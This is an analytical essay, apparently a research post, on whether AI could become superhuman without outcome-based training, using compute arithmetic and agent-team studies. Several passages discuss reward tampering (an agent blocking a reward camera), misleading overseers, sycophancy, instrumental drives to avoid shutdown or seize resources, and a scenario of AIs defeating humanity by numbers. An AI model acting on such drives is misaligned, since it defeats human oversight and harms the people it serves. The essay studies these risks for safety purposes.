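# Superhuman AI capability without outcome-based training

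## Four ways to surpass humans, and what counts as outcome-based training

A superintelligence is a general intelligence that far outperforms the best human brains in every important cognitive domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave roughly that definition in his answer to the website Edge's 2009 annual question, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how such a mind could come about. AI developers today mostly train a system to predict or copy what people have written and done, then reward it for results, such as winning a game, writing a program that passes its tests, or completing a task. How far prediction and copying alone could take a system is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "surpassing humans" means.

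### Speed, number, quality and breadth

Bostrom's third chapter describes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the speed form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom estimates that an emulation at ten thousand times biological speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (913 years, if the day is eight hours). The emulation in this example need not have better ideas than the original person would eventually have reached.

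A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies, governments and academic fields are ordinary collective intelligences. A research institute staffed by a million well-organised copies of one good scientist might be a superhuman one. A participant in the researcher Katja Grace's 2014 online reading group on the book fairly objected, under her post *Superintelligence 5*, that a collective has to meet a higher standard than a speed superintelligence. The collective has to beat humanity's present organisation, which is already far ahead of any individual, while a speed superintelligence only has to beat a person. Anyone who calls a collective "superhuman" therefore has to specify whether they mean better than a person or better than existing institutions.

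A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, also require it to be at least as fast as the typical human mind. Grace's summary of the chapter omits this requirement, which keeps speed and quality separate. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not prove a theorem. The definition needs the words "in practice" because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could in principle carry out any computation a machine can. Without those words, every advantage in quality would count as only an advantage in speed.

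A narrow example comes from the board game Go. In the second game between the program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move was a blunder and understood how strong it was only after the game. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that a human overseer could not have predicted how much the move would help. AlphaGo plays only Go, so this falls well short of superintelligence. It also owed much of its strength to training on wins, which is one reason to suspect that quality and outcome-based training go together.

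Present AI suggests a fourth form, superhuman breadth, which is expert knowledge of more fields than any one person could master. A system that could advise a cardiologist, a tax lawyer and a metallurgist, each as well as a good colleague could, would have it even if it worked at human speed and never told any of them something their best colleague didn't know. Breadth is not one of Bostrom's three forms, but he described something similar in his Edge answer, where he noted that each new copy of a machine mind could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. Grace also came close when she observed that a group often outperforms an individual because its members bring diverse knowledge and approaches, and then pointed out that one fast system could use varied approaches at different times.

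Her remark was part of a wider doubt about whether greater numbers are a separate kind of superiority. A baker can improve, she wrote, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A collective seemed to her to be a way to work faster or do better things. It works only on tasks that can be split into parallel parts, loses effort to communication, and cannot finish any single part as quickly as a fast mind could. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. So a comparably fast single mind can probably do anything a collective can, at least as well.

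In the discussion under Grace's post, Phil Goetz went further. He claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew, so adding scientists had produced almost no increase in the rate of advances. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Goetz's data were unpublished and nobody in the exchange could separate the two explanations, so his claim is weak evidence about what a million machine copies would achieve. Grace's point about means and ends seems right to me as a matter of definition, but number should still be listed separately because developers would increase it in a different way, by copying a system instead of speeding it up or improving it. Bostrom thought the forms differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, since each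 could eventually build the others.

### What outcome-based training is

Outcome-based training changes a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, according to the results that its own outputs or actions bring about. For a language model learning mathematics, it goes like this. The model writes a complete solution. A program compares the final answer with the correct one. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the reward in its barest form: for a solution of $T$ tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes),

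$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No token before the last earns anything by itself. Training then pushes up the expected reward over solutions $y$ to a problem $x$,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(y)\,],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The subscript on the expectation carries most of the definition. The solutions come from the model itself, so a change in the parameters changes which results occur, and the procedure looks for the changes that make good results more frequent, by whatever route.

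Pretraining, by contrast, trains a model to predict the next token of a text that somebody has already written. It minimises $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. A poor prediction increases the loss, but no prediction changes the text or has any other effect on the world that could feed back into training.

Imitation learning turns such predictions into actions. The system learns what a person would do in a given context, then does it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks people cannot do it. Someone can predict the sounds a friend is about to make, but saying the words requires motor commands to the larynx, which the prediction does not contain. In a language model, predicting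 the next token and producing it are the same operation, so the model can behave competently without ever having been rewarded for it.

Supervised prediction of measured facts is easier to confuse with outcome-based training, because the training targets are real-world measurements. When a model learns to forecast the next day's temperature from weather records, training corrects its forecasts against the recorded temperatures. But the forecasts did not cause those temperatures, and the model gets no credit for changing anything, so this kind of training, like next-token prediction, is not outcome-based.

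Approval of single steps lies closest to the line. An overseer looks at one action, judges how useful it is likely to be, and the system learns from that judgement without waiting for the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues built their method on this difference. An ordinary reinforcement learner, choosing action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

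the reward now plus the discounted rewards to come. Their agent maximises only $r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. In one of their experiments an agent moves blocks around a small simulated grid and can interfere with the camera on which its reward depends. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces an agent that blocks the camera and then scores twice. The approval-trained agent scores with one block and leaves the camera alone.

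They also prove a theorem about incentives, in which an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could increase the agent's reward. The ordinary learner has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present to the end of the episode. The approval-trained agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval itself. The incentive to control approval is a weakness, since the agent may still learn to mislead its overseer. The proof also requires that approval ignore observed consequences. When the researchers let the feedback depend on outcomes, the cheating could return. So approval of single steps counts as training without outcomes only while the overseer judges each step by its predicted consequences. The researchers concede that an agent confined to steps an overseer can appreciate will not learn brilliant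 moves that nobody understands, a limitation that bears directly on quality superintelligence.

### The borderline cases

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, treats process supervision and outcome supervision as two ends of a spectrum. Any sharp line between them is partly a convention, and four cases need to be classified.

In human preference training, people compare a model's finished answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers disagree about whether to call this outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) does so because the signal covers the whole output, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) counts it among methods that rely solely on outcome-level rewards. The reverse-curriculum paper quoted above reserves the term for supervision based on correctness, not on what people prefer.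 The wider usage fits the definition better, and preference training counts as outcome-based, because a rater's verdict results from the model's own answer and the training adjusts the parameters according to that verdict.

I hold that ruling with less confidence than the others, because when the whole exchange is one reply, rating the reply is much like approving a single step. Farquhar and colleagues treat sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a single-step fault that their method cannot fix. The essay *the standard analogy*, on the forum LessWrong, also points out that preference training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, and that the penalty becomes enormous for outputs the pretrained model would almost never produce. If so, most of the ability comes from copying the steps humans would take, and the ratings only guide how it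 is used. That may well be true of many chatbots, but the strict ruling is still safer, because it prevents a chatbot trained on thousands of human ratings from being counted as a system that nobody selected for results.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher acquired its skill through outcome-based training, the student's skill also counts as a product of that training. The student itself is trained only by imitation, which falls outside the literal definition of outcome-based training, but the teacher had to go through outcome-based selection before there was any skill to copy. Such a student is therefore not an example of what arises without outcome-based training, however well experiments show that the skill transfers.

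Imitation of people counts as training without outcomes, although the same reasoning seems to disqualify it. It counts because the human record already exists, and a developer who learns from it does not have to run outcome-based training on any machine. But evolution selected human brains for reproductive results, and each person learns from reward throughout life. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes stresses that humans invented language, science and industry with no outside source of training data, and he credits the reinforcement learning and planning in their brains. An imitator's skill may therefore come from people who acquired it through selection or reward, in which case its success is little evidence that anyone could have acquired the skill without them.

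The remaining case is using a checker to pick the best of many answers. Whether this counts as outcome-based training depends on when the selection happens. Outcome selection at the time of use does not count. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter language model write 96 solutions to each of a set of grade-school word problems, after seeing only five worked examples in its prompt. When they took the most common final answer, 41.5% of the problems were wrong. When a separately trained checker weighed the same kind of samples, the error fell to 27.8%. The parameters of the model that wrote the solutions were identical in both cases.

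The researchers also ran a loop that does count as outcome-based training. They generated solutions, kept those with correct final answers and trained the model on them. They call the training stage distillation, although the model is learning from its own filtered solutions. The error under majority voting dropped to 23.5%, and to 16.6% with a checker added. Some uses of a checker also filter by results, but this loop is outcome-based because the filtered solutions update the model's parameters. The benefits of the two kinds of selection evidently add up, at least on problems whose answers a program can check quickly.

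| Method, with 96 samples per problem | Final answers wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, most common answer | 41.5% |
| Prompted model, checker | 27.8% |
| Model trained on its own correct solutions, most common answer | 23.5% |
| Model trained on its own correct solutions, checker | 16.6% |

The checker is also trained, and the terms for its training can mislead. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists such checkers among the ways to improve a model after its training is over. In that paper, a checker trained with "outcome supervision" learns from whether the final answer was right, while one trained with "process supervision" learns from human marks on every step. Lightman and colleagues compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The process-supervised checkers did better at every amount of data they tried, partly because a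 solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Both terms describe how the checker is trained, not how the model that writes the solutions is rewarded. Under outcome supervision, the checker learns to predict a measured fact, which is whether another model's solution reached the right answer.

A pretrained model with a checker attached counts as a system without outcome-based training, because the checker does not change the model's parameters. However, choosing the top-scoring answer still selects for results, and when there are enough answers to choose from, some of those chosen will be ones that fool the checker. The system's results therefore do not show what the model could do without any selection for results.

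### Why the source of drives matters

Instrumental drives are tendencies, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that serve almost any goal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that rational agents converge on such sub-goals because they raise the chance of achieving whatever the agent is after. The argument concerns agents that choose actions for their results, and intelligence alone does not make a system such an agent. Byrnes sees only two workable explanations for an AI's impressive feats. One is consequentialism, a search for actions that bring about desired futures. Reinforcement learning and planning supply this, and he expects it to be ruthless by default. The other is imitation of people, who mostly are not ruthless. The simplest argument for imitation, which Cohen and Hutter make in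 *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. They also address an objection they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that good prediction needs some inner part to direct attention towards a goal, and that this part would find it useful to seize resources. They answer that such a part has only ever affected the computation it belongs to, and has no need to model anything after the prediction is made. If they are right, instrumental drives come from selection for results and not from intelligence, so more intelligent systems would have these drives only where a capability needs such selection.

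The danger then depends on which capabilities need outcome-based training. If only quality needs it, developers could build fast, numerous and widely knowledgeable systems without this particular source of danger, but would face it again when they pursued quality. Byrnes expects this, and expects developers to supply the consequentialism because superintelligence is worth so much. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* goes further and argues that any AI able to do hard, novel science will behave approximately as a consequentialist, which would bring the danger back however the system was trained. Measurements have not settled the matter. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 test scenarios to successive versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think and had another model flag reasoning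 about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers, 38.2% after preference training and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, before falling to 11.8% by the end. So outcome-based training does not always raise the rate. The initial 25% also suggests that imitation alone can produce such reasoning, unless the example answers themselves came from outcome-trained models. However, two judging models agreed on only about 69% of the verdicts, and writing about avoiding shutdown is not the same as having a drive to avoid it. I would treat the result as little more than a warning against the simplest version of the theory.

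| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could a system do human-level intellectual work much faster than people without outcome-based training? | |
| Number | Could many such systems together far outperform existing human institutions without it? | |
| Quality | Could a system do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice without it? | |
| Breadth | Could a system have expert knowledge of more fields than any one person could master without it? | |

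## Calculations and measurements: speed and number from hardware and copying

A developer can make a model faster and run more copies of it after training has ended. A finished language model is a file of parameters. To use it, a computer loads the file, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A faster chip shortens each round of this loop, and a second computer with the same file can run a second copy. Neither change involves comparing the model's output with a goal or altering its parameters. A base model therefore gains from faster hardware and copying in the same way as a model that has gone through reinforcement learning.

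Running a model faster or in more copies adds no training signal by itself. If the developer then trains the model on the copies' successes, that is outcome-based training. A collective that keeps whatever works while its members' parameters stay fixed is harder to classify. The remaining questions are how much speed and how many copies the hardware allows, and how much capability they add.

### How much faster

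According to figures from Bostrom's book, summarised in Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times. Nerve impulses travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. The emulated brain that does a thousand years of work in a day would run at a million times biological speed, only a tenth of the ten-million-fold difference between electronic components and neurons.

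A machine may need many more steps than a brain does for the same piece of thinking, so a mind built from such components would not necessarily run ten million times faster. To produce one token, a large language model performs billions of multiplications in dozens of layers, which must run one after another. The chips also spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. The speed of an emulated brain would depend on how long a computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity, which has not been measured because nobody has emulated a human brain.

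The writing speed of language models is easier to observe. In 2025, a large commercial model typically wrote about 100 tokens a second, though speeds varied widely with the size of the model and the chips it ran on. At three-quarters of an English word per token, that is 4,500 words a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at roughly 240, so such a model writes about 30 times as fast as a person talks and nearly 20 times as fast as a person reads.

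These are round numbers, and they probably overstate the speed advantage on hard problems, because many recent models write out long working before they answer. A model that needs 10,000 tokens of working takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second, so a person who sees the answer at once will finish first. The model is still faster on a long report or a large program, provided it can do the work at all. Faster hardware won't help a base model that can't keep track of a long proof.

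### What faster thought cannot shorten

To a very fast mind the outside world would seem very slow. Grace's summary mentions that such a mind might cope partly by being tiny, or by living in a virtual world, but a project that needs a chemical reaction, a clinical trial or somebody's signature still has to wait for it. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl analysed the same problem in 1967 for machines that can speed up only part of a calculation. Suppose thinking takes up a share $p$ of a project's time and becomes $s$ times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes $(1-p)+p/s$, so the whole project speeds up by

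$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes $0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109$ of its original time, which makes it about 9 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thought | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Thought infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
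| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, the share of the work that consists of thinking matters far more than the speed. A mathematician's work is close to the bottom row of the table, while a drug developer's is probably nearer the top, or above it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* lists examples from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of things that faster intelligence cannot hurry. They include the decades it takes to learn a medicine's long-term effects on people and the wait until the constitution allows an election.

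The limit already shows in software, where almost all the work is thinking. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude writes code at Anthropic so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic could remove this delay by letting machines review the code, but an agricultural researcher cannot remove a growing season that way. The share $1-p$ therefore includes both steps that physically take time and steps done by people because a company does not yet trust machines to do them. Both count the same way in Amdahl's formula, although the second kind can shrink.

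People who study AI development disagree about the size of $p$ in AI research itself. Anthropic has estimated that its staff's productivity uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it observes to double overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets this as a claim that labour would have to be about 40 times faster to double progress. The post rejects that claim and gives 5 times faster as its own guess. Both estimates concern serial labour, where every researcher works faster, rather than the addition of more researchers.

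Under Amdahl's formula, if doubling progress takes 5 times faster labour, then labour takes up about 63% of the time, and even infinitely fast labour could speed up progress only 2.7 times. If doubling takes 40 times faster labour, the share is about 51% and the ceiling is barely above 2. The two estimates therefore differ less on the ceiling than on how soon progress would approach it. This calculation is crude because the formula assumes a fixed mix of work. Researchers who could think 40 times faster would design each experiment more carefully and perhaps need fewer of them, which would raise the ceiling. Neither estimate is a measurement, and the Redwood post presents its own as a guess.

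### How many copies the training hardware can run

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has just finished training owns or rents enough hardware to run a great many copies. The number follows from two standard approximations. Running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about $6N$ per token, because the computer uses $2N$ to make the same prediction and about $4N$ more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

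Training on $D$ tokens therefore costs $6ND$ operations. If the run lasted $T$ seconds, the hardware performed $6ND/T$ operations a second. One copy that writes $r$ tokens a second uses $2Nr$. Dividing gives

$$\text{copies} = \frac{6ND/T}{2Nr} = \frac{3D}{Tr}.$$

The size of the model drops out, since a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion. Take $D$ = 15 trillion tokens, a large pretraining run by the standards of 2024, $T$ = 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and $r$ = 10 tokens a second. Then

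$$\frac{3 \times 15 \times 10^{12}}{7.776 \times 10^{6} \times 10} \approx 580{,}000.$$

In the time that training took, the same machines could write three times as much text as the model read. The formula doesn't include reinforcement learning or any other training after pretraining, so the result holds for a base model. Each of the 580,000 copies would write about 450 words a minute, three times the pace of speech. Running all 168 hours of the week, the copies would work as many hours as about 2.4 million people with forty-hour jobs.

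The result depends chiefly on the assumption that the hardware is as efficient in use as in training, and it is usually less efficient. During training the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. A model that is writing has to produce one token at a time, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each one. Operators recover much of the loss by running many conversations together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but each conversation also needs memory for its own text. If the hardware did a tenth as much useful arithmetic per second in use as in training, the number of copies would fall to 58,000. Processing input text also takes operations, so the number would be lower for copies that work through long documents, which read far more than they write, while better software would raise it.

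On the same hardware, running copies faster also means running fewer of them. The machines in the example can write 5.8 million tokens a second in total, enough for 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second or 58,000 at 100. Grace argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, which would be a reason to prefer the smaller, faster group. But a single copy's speed is limited because it has to run its layers in order and read its parameters from memory. Past that limit, more hardware can only add copies, so developers end up with large numbers of them even if they would rather have speed.

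Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arrived at a much larger number in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take about $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. He adapted these figures from Ajeya Cotra's biology-based estimate of the computing such an AI would need, and assumed the AI would arrive around 2036. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives $10^{16}$ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The training hardware could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal by his count to between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky used the estimate to argue that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through their numbers.

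On the same measure, the 15-trillion-token example gives about 140,000 copies running for a year each, roughly 2,200 times fewer. The difference comes entirely from the ratio of training compute to running compute. For a model that writes 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's figures would correspond to training on about 33 quadrillion tokens, far more text than any developer has used in pretraining. His estimate is therefore too high for models trained as they were in the mid-2020s. It could still be right if a human-level system needed that much training, but much of the training would then have to be something other than reading human-written text. He presented the figures as a simplified illustration, and Cotra's report as an exercise in setting bounds.

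Actual use is more modest so far. Anthropic counted about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times. An agent here is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a web search or a program and reading the results. The count covers only Anthropic's internal work, so it measures how many agents the company found useful for that work and could supervise, not how many its hardware could run.

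According to the same report, Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it made more than a billion such decisions that month. With 30,000 agents running at any moment, this suggests that each agent acted about every 80 seconds, or somewhat more often. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 8,000 tokens in that time. The agents must spend some of the interval on long reasoning and some waiting for programs to finish. The waiting is another case of Amdahl's limit, on a scale of seconds.

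### What more agents add

A large number of separate copies will not outperform existing institutions until someone or something divides the work among them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and reviewed it. In a third, the agents debated as equals. The last combined a coordinator with some discussion between members.

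The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools and roughly the same total computation, which the agents in a team had to share.

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
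| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average across all results was a loss of 0.3%, but individual results ranged from a large gain to the loss of most of the successes. Financial analysis and Minecraft had different results because only the financial tasks could be divided among agents. One agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered each thinly.

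The Minecraft tasks ask an agent to make an object from materials, and each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, leaving only the third with necessary work. The researchers' complexity scores for the financial and Minecraft tasks were almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42, so difficulty was not the explanation.

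Because the budgets are matched, the study tests how well a team divides a fixed amount of thinking. A developer with 580,000 copies has a separate budget for each one. It can avoid the 70% loss on a sequential task by giving the task to one copy while the others do something else, so extra copies add about nothing on such tasks. For tasks that divide, the study probably understates the gain, because a team with more total computation could cover more ground at the same depth. As in Amdahl's law, the part of a project that one agent has to do in order limits how much the project can gain from agents working side by side.

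Coordination also becomes more expensive as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns to the number of agents $n$ and obtained

$$\text{turns} = 2.72 \times (n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

An exponent above 1 means that the number of turns grows faster than the team. A single agent needed about 7 turns on average, and the fit predicts about 157 for a team of ten. The researchers also tested teams of one to nine agents with two Google models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, and the stronger, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained little beyond five under a coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar turning point in building applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose, along with the total. Token use measures only cost, however, and a larger team may still be worth having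 if it produces a better application.

Kim and colleagues also infer from their data that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. If this rule held generally, adding agents would become less useful as individual models improved. The evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule rests on a statistical term that combines the single agent's score with the size of the team, and this term was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The single agent's score alone remained significant, but that means little more than that teams succeed more often where individuals do. The rule did fit 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but each of those tests used only 20 tasks.

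Copies of one model may also lack the variety that makes a human group useful. Colleagues know different things and make different mistakes, whereas copies tend to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues saw no correction of errors when agents worked alone and nobody compared their answers. With a coordinator or a debate, factual errors fell by 23% on average. On the web tasks, teams of different models under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points above those teams, mostly because of their stronger members. Checking answers therefore helped more than mixing models did, although 13 mixed teams on one set of tasks are limited evidence.

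The copy calculation involves 580,000 agents, so applying evidence from teams of three to nine means extrapolating by almost five orders of magnitude, even from the largest team. Large groups can at least form without a manager. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that around 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together without anyone telling them to.

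Nearly all the agents in these studies had outcome-based training. The nine models that Kim and colleagues used are commercial products, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none is a base model. The studies therefore don't show how well teams of agents without this training would perform. A base model can be copied just as easily, but a team member has to keep to its assignment, report its findings in a form the others can use, and stop when it has finished. Base models continue whatever text they receive, and are often poor at all of this. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models did better under every arrangement, so if a lack of outcome-based training makes individual agents weaker, a team of them will probably be weaker too.

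### Returns to more researchers

Human science offers evidence on a larger scale than any experiment with agents. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of several industries with the number of people doing research in them. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but they estimated that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher had fallen by the same factor. They also found declines in farming and medicine.

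This is better evidence than Goetz's unpublished count of significant advances, and it points in the same direction. But it does not support his conclusion that adding scientists accomplishes almost nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, the extra researchers kept the chip industry's pace up, and with its 1971 staff the industry would now advance far more slowly. A commenter who replied to Goetz under *Superintelligence 5* made the same point about science as a whole. The commenter found it very doubtful that progress would continue at the same rate if the scientific establishment were cut back to its size in the 1700s, as Goetz's theory implies.

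The same commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how research in a field gets harder. The first paper needed little more than a flake of the material with a few wires attached, and it contributed to a Nobel prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking large, perfectly clean sheets of graphene and boron nitride, wiring them at exact points and then destroying the surface they lay on. The commenter had done one of the simple experiments and could not do another like it because it would no longer be new. A million machine researchers would face the same problem sooner because they would use up the easy experiments faster.

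Goetz's explanation was a shortage of attention. The $N$ researchers in a field can read only so many papers, and they mostly read a few authors who are already well known, so the number of people whose work gets read grows much more slowly than $N$. If this is the main cause, machines might escape it. Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, as Grace summarizes it, includes the ability of some kinds of AI to share memories directly, and copies that could do this would not need to find and read one another's papers. If the main cause is instead that ideas get harder to find, better communication would help much less. Bloom and his co-authors measured the decline without separating these causes, but the main cause makes a large difference to what a collective of copies could do.

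Organising a group takes time as well as attention. Grace observed that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. When somebody steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee reacts as fast as any individual would, but the company decided how to handle theft months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there. Faster members would shorten such delays. A collective of fast copies could therefore be much faster than a human institution of the same size and still be slow compared with its individual members.

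Anthropic has suggested that companies of 100 people could come to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, The Decoder reports. The change inside Anthropic so far is much smaller. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, and the main result, published in November, was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much. He said METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Any extra chips and staff that Anthropic added during the year would account for part of the doubling, so crediting all of it to the growth in machine labour would overstate that growth's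 effect. The amount of machine labour almost certainly grew by much more than a factor of two.

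## Proofs and small experiments: when an imitator outperforms its sources

Faster chips and extra copies let a model do more work, but they don't make any single answer better. A language model that has only learned to imitate people might still give better answers than they do, because it imitates many people at once, and a group can sometimes do better than any of its members.

### Why perfect imitation only averages

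Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the question in mathematical form. Suppose $k$ experts choose moves or answer questions. Given an input $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ gives the output $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good that output is, and $R(f)$ is the average reward, over a set of test inputs, of anyone who answers according to $f$. A model $\hat f$ trained on the experts' pooled answers achieves transcendence if

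$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

The imitator has to beat the best expert, not just the average one. The reward is used only to score the model after training.

Now give the model unlimited data and let it learn any pattern at all. If every expert is equally likely to have answered each input, training drives the model to the exact mixture of its sources, $\hat f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Its score is then

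$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. This is the paper's Proposition 1. A perfect imitator of a mixed group is worse than its best member unless all the members are equally good.

The proposition assumes that the model gives each answer exactly as often as it predicts it. A developer can change that without touching the parameters, by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. In its usual form, the setting turns the model's predicted probabilities $p$ into

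$$p_\tau(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y'|x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1, the model's answer probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the differences between them, and near 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. That is the most common answer among its sources, so low-temperature sampling works like a vote. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other.

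Suppose 30% of players choose the best move in a chess position and the rest are spread over ten other moves, at 7% each. An imitator that samples at temperature 1 finds the best move 30% of the time, and near temperature 0 it almost always does. But if 40% of players make the same tempting mistake, 30% find the best move, and the remaining 30% are spread over nine other moves, an imitator sampling near temperature 0 almost always makes the mistake.

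| Temperature | Best move, when mistakes scatter | Best move, when 40% share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 24% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the sources share a mistake, lowering the temperature slightly still helps because it suppresses their scattered errors. Lowering it further makes the imitator choose the popular mistake more often and the best move less often.

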